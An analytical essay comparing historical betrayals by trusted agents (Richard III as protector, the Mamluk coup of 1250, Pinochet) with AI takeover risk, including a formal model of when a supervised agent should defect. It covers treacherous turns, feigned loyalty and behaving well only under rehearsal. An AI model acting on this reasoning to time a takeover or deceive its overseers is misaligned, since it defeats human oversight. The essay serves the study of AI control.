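Axelrod's model explains when an agent should exploit trust it already has, and Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) explains how the agent gains that trust. In Sobel's model, one party must decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain, and can judge the other's reliability only by its actions. People therefore become credible by providing accurate and valuable information or useful services. An enemy has a reason to do the same until it would gain more from a single deception than from continued trust.

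In *Reputation Pays*, Salonen and Wiberg (1987) give an example that follows work by the economists David Kreps and Robert Wilson. The board of an organisation such as a trade union club chooses a chairman each year for five years. A dull candidate is worth 0.5 to the board each year. An abler one is worth 1 if he follows the board's policy and nothing if he follows his own. The board thinks there is a one-in-three chance that he is loyal. If it were choosing for only one year, it would pick the dull candidate, because the abler one's expected value is only a third.

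Over five years, the disloyal man has a reason to delay betrayal. In office he gets 2 points a year for following the board's policy and 3 for following his own, but out of office he gets at most 1. Betraying the board early would gain him one point but lose him his later years in office. So for three years he does exactly what a loyal man would do, and the board appoints him even though it knows a disloyal man would behave this way. In the fourth year he betrays the board with probability one half. If he doesn't, the board's estimate of the probability that he is loyal rises from a third to a half, and it becomes indifferent between the two candidates for the last year. If it appoints him again, he betrays it that year.

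The board's estimate stays at one in three for the first three years, but in that time the board gets good work out of a disloyal man. Salonen and Wiberg remark that an attractive enough post can keep an able revolutionary quiet for a very long time without changing his ideology.

Institutions often strengthen this effect by starting people on small matters and promoting them. Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, studied an adviser who informs a possibly biased decision-maker, and let the parties choose how much was at stake in each period. When the possible conflict of interest was large, the best arrangement began with small stakes and increased them. If the conflict was worse, the stakes started smaller and grew faster, because a strongly biased party will behave only if there is much more to gain later. Some biased parties reveal themselves early in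 this arrangement, but those who don't will reach the largest decisions with the best reputations.

Some deceivers can also regain trust and deceive again. *Dynamic Persuasion* (2026) describes a policy in which a sender tells the truth until trust reaches an upper threshold, deceives until trust falls below a lower one, and then returns to the truth. MI5 could not count on such a second chance in June 1944 and planned for one great deception.

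### A model in which the odds improve

Garbo had to wait for an occasion, but a general or an AI system might instead wait for its chances of success to improve. That reason for waiting disappears if an attempt always succeeds, as *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) assumes for an AI system that faces a fixed risk of shutdown at every step. If the risk is 1 per cent and the system discounts the future by 1 per cent a step, obedience is worth about 50 steps of reward and a takeover about 99, minus the losses from fighting. Waiting never makes a takeover more worthwhile, so the system should seize control at once or never.

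A simple model shows what changes when the odds grow. It is an illustration with invented numbers. Let an agent's chance of success at time t be

p(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−k(t − t0))).

This S-shaped curve starts near zero, passes one half at time t0 and levels off near one, with k setting how fast it climbs. Supervisors catch or replace the agent at a constant rate h, so its chance of still being in place at time t is e^(−ht). An agent that cares only about success will pick the time that maximizes e^(−ht)p(t).

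Waiting a moment longer raises the chance of success at a proportional rate of k(1 − p) and lowers the chance of surviving until then at rate h. At first the gain is larger. It shrinks as p approaches one, and the agent should strike when the two are equal. This happens at

p* = 1 − h/k,

as long as h is smaller than k and the agent's odds start below p*. If h is as large as k, waiting never pays and the agent strikes immediately, whatever its chances.

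With h = 0.2 and fast growth (k = 1), the agent waits until it has an 80 per cent chance of success. With slow growth (k = 0.25), it strikes at 20 per cent because it expects its supervisors to remove it before its odds get much better. Slow growth therefore makes the agent strike earlier in its rise, when most attempts fail, but not necessarily sooner in time. If both agents start with a 1 per cent chance, the fast one strikes at about time 6 and the slow one at about time 13.

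Out of a thousand fast agents, about 242 succeed, 60 try and fail, and supervisors remove the rest before they try. Out of a thousand slow agents, about 15 succeed and 61 fail. Slower growth gives supervisors more time to remove agents before they strike, which prevents most of the successes but hardly changes the number of failed attempts. Supervisors get a warning if they catch an agent plotting, but not if they replace it on schedule with a newer one.

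### What the agent stands to lose

So far the agent has lost nothing by failing, because its supervisors would have removed it sooner or later anyway. To relax this, put a failed attempt at 0 and a successful one at 1, and let v be what the agent can expect on the same scale if it never strikes. Being removed now costs it only p − v, since it would have had v in any case. The best moment to strike then satisfies

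k p*(1 − p*) = h(p* − v),

and with h = 0.2 the agent waits for these chances of success:

| Growth of the odds | v = 0 | v = 0.25 | v = 0.5 | v = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast (k = 1) | 80% | 86% | 91% | 98% |
| Medium (k = 0.5) | 60% | 74% | 84% | 97% |
| Slow (k = 0.25) | 20% | 56% | 74% | 95% |

Suppose supervisors punish failed attempts, and the punishment hurts the agent as much as success would please it. If being found out while waiting brings no extra penalty, v is 0.5, and the slow agent now waits for a 74 per cent chance of success instead of 20 per cent. Out of a thousand slow agents, successes fall from about 15 to 8, and failures fall from 61 to 3. The punishment nearly halves successful betrayals, but it also prevents almost all of the failed ones that might have warned the supervisors.

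If supervisors punish an agent caught waiting as severely as one that tries and fails, v returns to zero and the threshold drops back to exactly 20 per cent. Similarly, a ruler who executes suspected plotters as readily as actual rebels gives plotters no reason to wait for better odds. However, v reaches zero only if supervisors penalise every agent they remove. If they retire some harmlessly, v lies between zero and its previous value.

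A tolerable loyal life has the opposite effect, like the well-paid chairmanship in Salonen and Wiberg's example. If service is worth half as much as a successful betrayal, v is again 0.5. If service is worth at least as much as a successful betrayal, the agent never strikes. However slowly its odds grow, the agent never strikes while its chance of success is below v, so only agents with little to lose would make the desperate attempts in the first column of the table.

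Impatience has the same effect as a higher risk of removal. An agent that discounts the future at a rate of 0.04 behaves as if the risk of removal, h, were 0.24, and the slow agent then strikes with only a 4 per cent chance of success. Misjudgement can matter even more. An agent that overestimates its odds eightfold will strike when it believes they are four to one in its favour, although they are really two to one against. Many coups fail, which may mean that the plotters were desperate or just misjudged their support.

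The weakest assumption is probably that h is constant. Garbo's reports made the Germans less inclined to send agents who might have exposed him, so his risk of discovery fell as his reputation grew. An agent that expects supervision to relax has another reason to wait. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly warns that apparent success in aligning advanced AI systems could make governments and companies complacent.

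### Whether smooth progress in AI will give warnings

Barak expects growing failures along the way, which is one reason to hope that smooth progress in AI will give warnings. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains that this is plausible for ordinary misbehaviour because developers can shut down and update a bad model, as a carmaker recalls a faulty car. It adds that smarter systems might instead make a treacherous turn. The timing model supports the hope of warnings only if AI systems' odds of success improve slowly relative to how fast developers catch or replace them, and if the systems have little to lose by failing.

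The second condition might well hold for some AI systems. Developers replace models often, and a model with unusual goals may expect them to retrain or retire it whether or not it rebels. *A “weak” AGI may attempt an unlikely-to-succeed takeover* gives this as a reason to expect early takeover attempts, but adds that the argument depends on how the system views its successors. If a later system is likely to bring about something the weak one values, the weak one does better by not rebelling. In that case, v is well above zero even for a system that expects to be retired next month.

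An AI could give warning by mistake even when calculation would lead it to wait. In *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, the blogger titotal (2024) argues that writers on AI risk concentrate on the most capable, nearly flawless system, and that faulty systems could guarantee earlier warnings.

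## Edward V and his protector: a weak ruler with a capable agent

A child king can hardly supervise the adults who govern for him, whereas the CIA, the FBI and German intelligence could have checked on their agents, though they often failed to. When Edward IV of England died on 9 April 1483, his twelve-year-old son became Edward V, and the boy's uncle Richard, Duke of Gloucester, soon governed for him as protector. By 26 June Richard was king himself. The case bears on AI because people may come to rely on systems far more capable than they are, and because an economist has used the example of a twelve-year-old monarch to argue that this need not be dangerous.

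### How Richard took the crown

Richard had an excellent record of service to his brother Edward IV. When another brother, George, Duke of Clarence, joined a rebellion against the king, Richard stayed loyal, followed Edward into exile in 1470 and fought for him the next year. He then governed the north of England for Edward and led an army into Scotland.

When his father died, the new king was at Ludlow in the care of his mother's brother, Earl Rivers. On 30 April Richard and the Duke of Buckingham intercepted the royal party on its way to London. They arrested Rivers and the king's half-brother Richard Grey, claimed to have foiled a plot by the queen's family, and took charge of the boy. His mother, Elizabeth Woodville, fled to sanctuary at Westminster with her younger son and her daughters.

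In May the royal council made Richard protector, which gave him custody of the king and control of the government. An earlier protectorate had ended when Henry VI was crowned in 1429, so Richard's could end with Edward's coronation, which the council had set for late June. The chancellor drafted a speech asking parliament to extend Richard's powers. Before parliament could meet, Richard accused Lord Hastings, one of Edward IV's closest friends, of plotting against him, and had him beheaded without trial on 13 June. Three days later, with armed men outside the sanctuary, Elizabeth gave up her nine-year-old son, who was next in line to the throne. Richard's men executed Rivers and Grey on 25 June.

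An assembly of lords and commoners then petitioned Richard to take the throne. According to Revealing Richard III's *The Pre-Contract*, which defends Richard, the petition stated that Edward IV had contracted to marry Lady Eleanor Talbot long before he married Elizabeth, so the later marriage was invalid and its children could not inherit. Parliament ratified the petition in early 1484. Critics reply that only a church court could rule on a marriage, and Richard never took the case to one. Eleanor had also died in 1468, two years before Edward V was born. After Henry VII's army killed Richard at Bosworth in 1485, Henry repealed the act unread and ordered every copy destroyed, according to the Richard III Society. By then nobody had seen Edward V or his brother for about two years. Historians generally assume they were murdered, and many suspect Richard.

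Historians also disagree about when Richard decided to take the crown. He may have planned it from April, or at first wanted only to protect himself from the queen's family. Once he had arrested the king's relatives, he had reason to fear what Edward would do to him once Edward grew up. The arrests were a visible warning, but a loyal protector who had discovered a real plot might have made them too. Hastings himself had supported Richard against the queen's family.

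### William Marshal, who did not usurp

Henry III became king in October 1216, aged nine, in much worse circumstances. Rebel barons had offered the throne to Louis, the French king's heir, and with him they held London and much of the country. The lords who stayed loyal chose William Marshal, a famous knight of about 70 who had served Henry's family for most of his life, as guardian of the king and kingdom. OUPblog's *The perennial problem of succession* (2022) describes how Marshal fought a civil war for Henry and made political concessions, including reissues of Magna Carta. He won a decisive battle at Lincoln in 1217, and Louis gave up his claim that autumn. When Marshal was dying in 1219, he entrusted Henry to the pope's representative, and Henry reigned until 1272.

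Marshal may have been more loyal than Richard, but he also had much less to gain from betrayal. He had no hereditary claim to the throne, and he needed Henry, whose right to inherit was the royalists' best argument against Louis. The pope, who was Henry's feudal overlord, had a representative helping to run the government, and the bishop of Winchester had charge of Henry's upbringing. Richard had a plausible claim to the throne, held both boys, and faced no rival with an army in England. Marshal's good conduct is therefore weak evidence of what he would have done in Richard's position.

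### How often children lost their thrones

The largest datasets on European monarchs do not give a separate deposition rate for children. Kokkonen and Sundell (2014), in *Delivering Stability*, studied 961 monarchs in 42 states between 1000 and 1800. Counting murders and deaths in civil wars as depositions, domestic opponents deposed 16 per cent of monarchs where the eldest son inherited and 49 per cent where the elite elected the king. Each extra year of age at accession raised the risk of deposition by about 2 per cent, so on that trend a twelve-year-old would face about 30 per cent less risk than a thirty-year-old. But a single trend fitted to all ages could easily miss a danger specific to childhood. The age effect was also not statistically significant when Kokkonen and Sundell used another scholar's list of depositions.

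Another of Kokkonen and Sundell's findings fits Edward's case better. Monarchs succeeded by brothers were four to six times as likely to lose the throne by force as those succeeded by sons. This is partly true by definition, since a brother who seizes the throne becomes the successor. They also point out that a young heir can wait to inherit, while an heir of about the ruler's own age cannot. Edward was a child with no son, and his nearest adult male heir, Richard, was 18 years older than he was, so Richard could hardly expect to inherit by waiting.

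In History Today's *Minor Monarchs*, Emily Joan Ward counts nearly a hundred rulers in Europe and Byzantium who came to the throne before the age of 15 between 500 and 1500. Violence against royal boys was fairly common early in this period. After the Frankish king Chlodomer died in 524, for example, his brothers killed two of his young sons. Such violence had become rarer by the eleventh century, partly because boys faced fewer adult rivals within the family. Ward (2017), in *Child Kingship in England, Scotland, France, and Germany, c.1050*, disputes that children's reigns were necessarily more violent than adults', whereas OUPblog states that they almost always brought instability. These views are partly compatible, because nobles can fight over who controls a king without wanting to replace him.

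Six English kings since the Norman Conquest came to the throne before they were 15: Henry III, Edward III, Richard II, Henry VI, Edward V and Edward VI. Only Edward V lost the crown to his guardian, Richard of Gloucester, although rivals deposed Richard II and Henry VI as adults. Six cases are too few to give a reliable rate, but Gloucester's behaviour was clearly unusual for an English regent. Adult rulers were not safe either. According to a University of Cambridge summary of his work, the criminologist Manuel Eisner studied 1,513 European monarchs between 600 and 1800 and found that 15 per cent of their deaths were murders.

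### Hanson's case for the clever adviser

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes two ways in which people might lose control to AI systems. The systems might pursue easily measured goals, such as fewer reported crimes, at the expense of what people want, such as fewer crimes. Training might also produce systems that seek influence. These systems would perform well in training to gain influence, then make a treacherous turn once people could no longer recover from a widespread failure of automated systems. Christiano expects this to happen during a war, a serious cyberattack or another crisis. More recently, Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* warns that training away easily noticed kinds of misaligned AI could leave influence-seekers, which are harder to remove.

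In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson replied that these fears don't fit what economists have learned about principals and agents. An *agency rent* is the extra that an agent can earn because others cannot see everything it knows and does. An example adapted from Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, shows where it comes from. A mine brings in $2,000 if its miner finds gold and $500 if he doesn't. Hard work raises his chance of finding gold from one third to two thirds, but the effort is as bad for him as losing $30. The owner cannot see how hard he works or fine him for finding nothing.

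If the miner's pay doesn't depend on the result, he won't work hard, and the mine will bring in $1,000 on average. A $90 bonus for finding gold is just enough to get him to work hard, because doing so then adds $30 to his expected pay. The mine now brings in $1,500 on average, and the owner keeps $1,440 of it. She pays $60 on average for effort worth $30, so the miner's rent is $30.

The miner in this model already reasons perfectly, so a cleverer one would not earn a larger rent. Hanson points out that economists usually assume agents reason perfectly and still find only modest losses. They have found that agents are harder to manage when they can hide more, are hard to replace or can coordinate easily, but not when they are more intelligent. If AI systems do twice as much for us and take twice as much for themselves, we are still better off. Hanson thinks it is far from obvious that a twelve-year-old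 king or queen would be worse off, on average, with a more capable adviser.

Competition strengthens his case. If several miners want the job, each will pay up to $30 for it, and the owner can recover the whole rent. Copying an AI system is much easier than training a new worker, so AI agents might compete even harder. Rivals also have a reason to report one another's misconduct, and courts can punish an agent who is much cleverer than the person he cheated. Most people already depend on doctors and fund managers whose work they cannot judge, and they are usually better off for it.

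### What the models leave out

The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong used Edward V as a counterexample. He also cited Athitayawong, a ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya in what is now Thailand, whose chief administrator deposed him after 36 days. Armstrong argued that economists find modest losses because they study agents whom strong institutions can punish, and that agents betray their principals completely when they can get away with it. He thought people could not count on institutions to restrain powerful AI systems. His example of the Guangxu Emperor of China was weaker, because the emperor was 27 when the Empress Dowager Cixi put him under house arrest in 1898. A reader objected that advisers have deposed many adult rulers too, so the useful evidence would be whether they depose children more often.

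Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson searched the economic literature and consulted specialists in 2020, and found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Most models assume that the principal knows everything the agent could do and that courts will enforce the contract. Carlier and Davidson thought it was reasonable to assume enforcement while AI systems are about as intelligent as people. They added that people would stop using AI systems they could not hold to an agreement, though people would have to notice the problem in time.

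They thought the bigger problem was that agency rents measure only some of the possible losses. If an employee buys a gun with her wages and later shoots her employer, the shooting is not an agency rent. Christiano told them that his scenario did not require unusually large rents, because AI systems could accumulate influence through ordinary ones and use it against people later.

Hanson answered that he had only put the burden of argument on those who think AI is radically different, and that critics can complain about unrealistic assumptions in any theory. He added that real principals are often unaware of what their agents might do, and that economists would have good reason to include this in their models if it explained many real failures. This is a fair defence of the theory where it applies, but the miner can only work hard or take it easy, whereas Richard could seize the throne. Competition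 for the job might even make such a theft more likely, because an applicant who expects to steal the mine can outbid every honest miner.

### What the two regencies can settle

Richard and Marshal were both very able, so ability alone does not explain why only one of them usurped. Marshal's ability probably saved Henry's throne, which supports Hanson. The two men also differed in what they could gain and in who could stop them, which supports Armstrong. England had a council, church courts and a parliament in 1483, but Richard killed or imprisoned councillors who might have resisted him, avoided the church courts, and had parliament confirm his title afterwards. Institutions like these protect a weak principal only if the agent cannot take them over.

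The two cases cannot show whether abler agents are worse for their principals on average. Suppose a mediocre protector would never usurp, and an able one would make the kingdom worth 20 per cent more to its king. The able one is then the better choice if he has less than a one-in-six chance of taking everything. Applying this to history would require knowing how often able and mediocre regents usurped, but Kokkonen and Sundell treated regents only as servants of the child. Some rulers prefer apparent loyalty to ability, as Chile's president did when he chose an army commander in 1973.

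A child king also differs from people who rely on AI. Edward would soon have grown up, so Richard's advantage over him was temporary and Richard had to act quickly. An AI system's advantage over its users may keep growing, which would give it a reason to wait.

Rauba and colleagues apply principal-agent theory to AI agents, including those that take instructions from another AI. The supervisor cannot see everything its subordinates read or compute, and checking it all would defeat the purpose of delegating. Rauba and colleagues divide scheming into two standard economic problems. *Moral hazard* involves hidden actions, as when an agent secretly works against its principal on its current task. *Adverse selection* involves hidden information about what kind of agent the principal has, as when a misaligned system is preparing a treacherous turn. If Richard already meant to take the crown when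 he became protector, his case was one of adverse selection; if he decided only in June, it was closer to moral hazard.

They admit that the distinction is less clear for AI because nobody has settled what counts as a contract with an AI system, and they suggest treating the system's public release as the equivalent. Their remedies are audits, reputation systems and rewards that make honesty worthwhile. These depend on someone other than the agent who can enforce the rules, but by late June 1483 Richard was enforcing them himself.

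## The Mamluks of Egypt: soldiers trained for loyalty who took the state

Many medieval Muslim rulers tried to avoid relying on men like Richard of Gloucester, who had royal blood, estates and followers of his own before he became protector. Instead, they bought boys abroad and raised them as soldiers. The Arabic word for such a soldier, *mamluk*, means "owned". In May 1250 the mamluks of a dead sultan of Egypt killed his son and heir, and former mamluks then dominated Egypt and Syria until 1517. The case is relevant to AI because the soldiers' masters had tried to train them to be loyal, as AI developers do with their systems.

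### What each part of the system was for

Merchants brought the boys from non-Muslim lands, partly because Islamic law forbade enslaving freeborn Muslims. In the thirteenth century most were Turks from the steppes north of the Black Sea. A boy had no family or local faction in Egypt to put before his master. He converted to Islam and spent years learning to ride and fight, which made him useful and attached him to his master's household. The master could later free him and make him an amir, an officer with troops of his own. An amir lived on land revenue, which the sultan granted him in return for service and could take back.

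The sons of mamluks were born free and Muslim, so they could not become mamluks. In principle, they did not inherit their fathers' rank or land either. This rule was meant to stop officers from founding powerful families, and it left the sultan with land and posts to give to the next recruits.

The historian David Ayalon reduced the system to three principles: loyalty to the master, solidarity among men who had served the same master, and a nobility that lasted one generation. *Ethnic Groups, Social Relationships and Dynasty in the Mamluk Sultanate (1250-1517)* (Yosef, 2012) tested these principles against a database of the elite's origins and family ties, and found that practice was much looser. By custom, adult sons had a claim to their fathers' land grants and a weaker claim to their rank and office. Until at least 1310, many mamluks were freed only when their master died. The limits on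 inheritance also weakened over time. *Land, Property Rights and Institutional Durability in Medieval Egypt* (Blaydes, 2018) shows that land shifted away from temporary, revocable grants under Mamluk rule, and that amirs turned land into religious endowments to provide for their families.

### A sultan with reasons to doubt his mamluks

The sultan whose mamluks carried out the coup was al-Salih Ayyub, of the Ayyubid dynasty, the family of Saladin, which ruled Egypt and much of Syria. *The Enigma of the Baḥrīyah and the Political Legacy of Sultan al-Ṣāliḥ* (Lev, 2023) traces his long and rather unhappy experience with slave soldiers. In about 1230, while governing Egypt in his father's absence, he bought between 400 and 1,000 of them, depending on the chronicler. His stepmother told his father that he meant to seize the country, and his father disinherited and exiled him. Some years later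 al-Salih lost Damascus to a relative, most of his mamluks deserted him, and he spent seven months in prison.

Al-Salih became sultan of Egypt in 1240 after a group of officers, including a former mamluk of his dead uncle, overthrew his brother and invited him to take the throne. He distrusted these officers, and at first he avoided public appearances and stayed in the Citadel of Cairo. He then arrested the conspirators and gave land grants to his own mamluks. By 1241 most of his amirs were men he had bought himself.

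He also created a corps called the Bahriyya, which later chroniclers associated with an island in the Nile where he built a citadel. Lev rejects the claim by some of these chroniclers that mamluks made up most of the sultan's army, because most soldiers in Ayyubid armies were freeborn. Lev thinks the Bahriyya mattered mainly as a pool of future amirs.

### The coup of 1250

Louis IX of France invaded Egypt in 1249 and took the port of Damietta, whose garrison had abandoned it. A rumour spread that al-Salih, who was by then very ill, would punish the garrison. Soldiers in his camp at al-Mansura, including several of his own mamluks, mutinied until a senior amir, Fakhr al-Din, calmed them.

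Al-Salih died at al-Mansura on 23 November. His widow Shajar al-Durr, a former slave, and the eunuch in charge of his mamluks kept the death secret while the French were still advancing. They sent for al-Salih's son Turanshah, who was living in exile on the upper Tigris, and put Fakhr al-Din in command until Turanshah arrived.

On 9 February 1250 about 1,400 French horsemen broke into al-Mansura and killed Fakhr al-Din, but they scattered through the streets and the defenders destroyed them. The chronicler Ibn Wasil, who knew Turanshah, credited al-Salih's mamluks with the victory. Lev once accepted this account but now doubts it, because nothing corroborates it and it suits Ibn Wasil's larger claim that the mamluks were al-Salih's true heirs. Turanshah arrived the day after the battle. His father's mamluks had welcomed him into Egypt, and many had asked him to confirm their posts and land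 grants. In April the Egyptians captured Louis.

Turanshah then announced that he wanted to replace the men his father's government had relied on. On 3 May his father's mamluks killed him. Johnston's *The Mamluk Revolution in Egypt, 1250*, following the crusader Jean de Joinville, describes how they attacked Turanshah after a feast and set fire to the tower where he took refuge.

None of the killers claimed the throne. Shajar al-Durr ruled for about three months, with an amir named Aybak commanding the army. She then had to marry Aybak, who took a royal title, while a six-year-old Ayyubid prince served as nominal sultan. Official documents carried both Aybak's name and the boy's for a while, but the boy ended up in prison.

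The Bahriyya did badly at first. Aybak had their leader murdered in January 1254, and most of them fled to Syria. Shajar al-Durr had Aybak killed in 1257 and was soon killed for it. Two years later Qutuz, one of Aybak's mamluks, deposed Aybak's son. Qutuz defeated the Mongols at Ayn Jalut in September 1260, and seven weeks later conspirators led by Baybars killed him. Baybars, who had been in prison with al-Salih twenty years earlier, became sultan the same day.

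### Did the mamluks hide their disloyalty or acquire it?

Al-Salih's mamluks had a good chance to take the state in the winter of 1249, when their master was dead, hardly anyone knew, and his heir, Turanshah, was several weeks' journey away. Instead, the sultan's household sent for Turanshah, and the mamluks welcomed him. They might still have been waiting for a safer time, since a coup during the French invasion could have lost them the country, and they killed Turanshah less than a month after the capture of Louis removed that danger. But if they had already been planning a coup, they would have had less reason to want him in Egypt.

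The threat of dismissal therefore seems the better explanation, although the evidence for it is imperfect. It comes from Ibn Wasil, who attended Turanshah's sessions at al-Mansura and was well placed to know, but who also wanted to show that Turanshah was unfit to rule. Lev points out that Turanshah had acted shrewdly in Damascus on his way to Egypt, rewarding the amirs and keeping his father's governor in office. Even if Turanshah made no explicit threat, the mamluks had reason to fear dismissal, because many of them owed their positions to al-Salih's purge of his predecessors' men.

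Father and son faced much the same problem, a court full of armed men who owed their careers to someone else. Al-Salih kept out of reach, made his arrests and had his own men ready to promote. Turanshah declared his intentions while his father's men were still all around him. In the timing model used earlier for Garbo, an announced purge makes removal more likely and makes loyal service worth less, and both changes lead an agent to strike at lower odds. (Modern presidential guards, such as those that deposed the presidents of Niger and Gabon in 2023, can put a new ruler in a similar position.)

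Some of al-Salih's mamluks may have been loyal to him personally, some to whoever was sultan, and others to whoever protected their income. All three kinds would have obeyed him while he lived and paid them, so he had no way to tell them apart. The difference between the first two became visible when he died, and the third kind became visible when his son threatened them. "Hidden" and "acquired" may therefore both be the wrong word for what happened. None of the mamluks had to be pretending, and neither does Bostrom's imagined AI system that wants to make its sponsor happy.

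Other successions suggest that loyalty to a master often did not pass to his son. Within a year of Turanshah's death, the ruler of Damascus invaded Egypt, and the mamluks he had inherited from his father defected to Aybak during the battle. Ibn Wasil thought they defected because they were Turks, like the mamluks on the other side. Amirs removed Baybars's son in 1279. The mamluks of a later sultan, Qalawun, were mostly loyal to him while he lived, but a group of amirs murdered his son in 1293.

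Loyalty to a master sometimes extended to his heirs. When Baybars died in Damascus in 1277, a mamluk he had freed concealed the death, much as al-Salih's household had done, then went to Cairo and handed power to Baybars's son. Qalawun's family held the throne almost continuously for about a century. *The Mamluk Conception of the Sultanate* (Levanoni, 2009) describes the Mamluks as ambiguous about both the rules of succession and the source of a sultan's power. A son had a recognised claim, but he also had to satisfy the amirs. A rival tradition was the "Law of the Turks", which Frenkel (2017), reviewing a book by the historian Loiseau, mentions along with regicide as a way of legitimising a new sultan.

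### Did slave armies make rulers less secure?

*The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise* (Blaydes and Chaney, 2013) found that sultans, whose soldiers were trained for loyalty, had shorter reigns than kings who depended on unruly nobles. It compared how long monarchs ruled in Western Europe and the Islamic world before 1500. Reigns were similar in length in the eighth century, but the gap between Christian kings and Muslim sultans then grew steadily. The Mamluk state had 47 sultans in 267 years, an average of 5.7 years each, while England had 13 kings over the same period.

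Blaydes and Chaney attribute this to how rulers raised their armies, not to treachery by slave soldiers. They argue that European kings relied on local lords to supply soldiers under feudal institutions, so they had to bargain with these lords and accept limits on their own power, which made their rule more stable. A sultan with an imported army could ignore the local notables, so similar limits did not develop. If they are right, an army with obligations only to the ruler weakens him in the long run even when it obeys him.

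The pattern in the data is more convincing than the explanation for it. Insecure rulers had more reason to buy soldiers, as al-Salih did, so short reigns may have encouraged the use of slave armies as well as resulting from it. Lev's finding that most soldiers in the Ayyubid armies were freeborn is also a problem for the theory, since the gap in reign lengths was growing well before 1250. Succession rules are a rival explanation. Kokkonen and Sundell found far fewer depositions where the eldest son inherited, and *The Rise of the Stationary Bandit* gives their reasoning, which is that a ruler without a successor cannot credibly promise future rewards, so the elite have little reason to stay loyal.

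*Feudalism as a Contested Concept in Historical Political Economy* notes that social scientists have cited Blaydes and Chaney's paper hundreds of times, while historians seem to have ignored it. Many historians distrust the word "feudalism", and they would also object that European rulers relied on levies long before Charlemagne, with whom Blaydes and Chaney begin their account.

The length of reigns is also an imperfect measure of stability. Beaumont (2004) describes how earlier historians deplored the violence of Mamluk politics and then had to explain how the system survived it for more than two and a half centuries. Sultans were in constant danger even though the regime was not. This offers little reassurance to a principal worried about betrayal, because the men who kept the regime going were often the ones who removed the sultan.

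### The Mamluks as a precedent for AI takeover

In 2025 Reed and Humzah Khan argued, in a deliberately playful essay, that the coup of 1250 is a historical precedent for an AI takeover. A ruling class created a group of servants from outsiders and gave them long training to make them obedient. The servants became better at their work than anyone else and gradually took on more of the state's power. During a war and a succession crisis, they controlled what others knew about the sultan's death. They killed his heir when he threatened to remove them, and installed figureheads to make the change look lawful. Later they took over the buying and training of new mamluks, which Reed and Khan compare to an AI system that can copy and improve itself. They conclude that training an agent to be loyal does not guarantee that it will stay loyal, and that the mamluks needed only skill and coordination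 in a crisis to take over, not superhuman intelligence.

The conclusion is better supported than the historical account behind it. Reed and Khan describe the mamluks' early obedience as perfect, but most of al-Salih's mamluks had already deserted him once, and some joined the mutiny of 1249. They also coordinated poorly. Lev describes the Bahriyya as a small corps without much cohesion, and they spent most of the next decade fleeing from one employer to another. The Ayyubids were insecure even before their servants turned on them, and al-Salih himself owed his throne to a coup by officers. Someone in Cairo in 1250 might have seen the killing of Turanshah as one more fight over a succession.

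The mamluks also had ordinary human motives. They wanted land, money and revenge, and many shared a language and years of service. An amir who feared for his land grant was defending a reward that his society agreed a loyal officer should have. An AI system has no such income to protect, and researchers have to test the models themselves to find out whether they resist planned replacement anyway. The Mamluks also lived on the revenue of Egyptian farmland, so they needed the population to survive and work. Reed and Khan observe that Cairo prospered under them and ask whether people could be as lucky again. An AI system that could run its own power plants and factories would have less reason to look after its subjects.

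The problem of a change of master does carry over to AI. Control of an AI system can pass to a new owner or government, and a system trained to serve one principal may not serve the next in the same way. Its record under the first principal is not enough to show how it will treat the second, just as al-Salih could not tell from his mamluks' obedience whom they would follow after him. Developers do have options that Turanshah lacked. They can retrain a system for its new principal, include changes of control in its training, and rehearse a handover many times beforehand, although a model that recognises a rehearsal may behave better in it than in a real handover.

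## Chile, 1973: a general chosen for his loyalty

Unlike Turanshah, who inherited soldiers his father had chosen, Salvador Allende chose his own army commander. Allende, a socialist who became president of Chile in 1970, appointed General Augusto Pinochet on 23 August 1973, largely because people he trusted thought Pinochet was loyal. Nineteen days later, Pinochet led the coup that overthrew Allende.

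### Why Allende trusted him

Chile's army had a tradition of staying out of politics. Its commander, General René Schneider, defended that tradition in 1970 and was killed in an attempt to kidnap him shortly before Allende took office. His successor, Carlos Prats, also defended it. When rogue army units tried to seize the presidential palace on 29 June 1973, Prats stopped them.

The National Security Archive's *Chile's Coup at 50* (2023), based on declassified American records, describes how the CIA funded Allende's opponents. CIA officers in Santiago wanted to focus on bringing about military intervention, but headquarters was more cautious. That summer, a CIA source reported that Prats was the Chilean plotters' main obstacle. The plotters did not consider Pinochet, the army's second most senior officer, a suitable replacement, and preferred another general, Manuel Torres.

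The plotters had reason to doubt Pinochet. *Golpes tangencial y frontal* (Timmermann, 2005) collects the recollections of people who dealt with him that year. Other generals remembered him insisting that a coup would be madness and would start a civil war. He once attended a committee of 15 generals and admirals that several plotters were using as cover, but he refused to discuss politics because the rules forbade it and offered to talk about economics instead. Prats let his generals attend these meetings because he relied on Pinochet to report anything improper.

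On 21 August officers' wives demonstrated outside Prats's house. Prats resigned two days later and recommended Pinochet as his successor. Pinochet promised to avenge the insult and asked every general for his resignation so that he could remove the disloyal ones, but he backed down when several refused. He told the defence minister, Orlando Letelier, that dismissing the hardliners at once would provoke violence, and asked for time. Either a plotter protecting his friends or a loyal commander with a weak hold on his army might have said this. Letelier found him servile and compared him to a barber who keeps brushing your collar until you tip him.

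Allende knew that a coup was likely. On 7 September leaders of his party drew up a list of officers he should retire, and Pinochet was not on it. The next day Prats warned Allende that a coup was imminent, but still believed Pinochet was loyal and expected the plotters to sweep him aside. On 9 September, according to Allende's doctor, the president told Pinochet that he was about to call a referendum. According to Inquirer News' *Pinochet and Allende*, when the coup began two days later Allende said, "Call Augusto, he's one of us!" By mid-afternoon the air force had bombed the palace and Allende had shot himself. Pinochet ruled until 1990, and his secret police murdered Prats in 1974 and Letelier in 1976.

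### When Pinochet joined the plot

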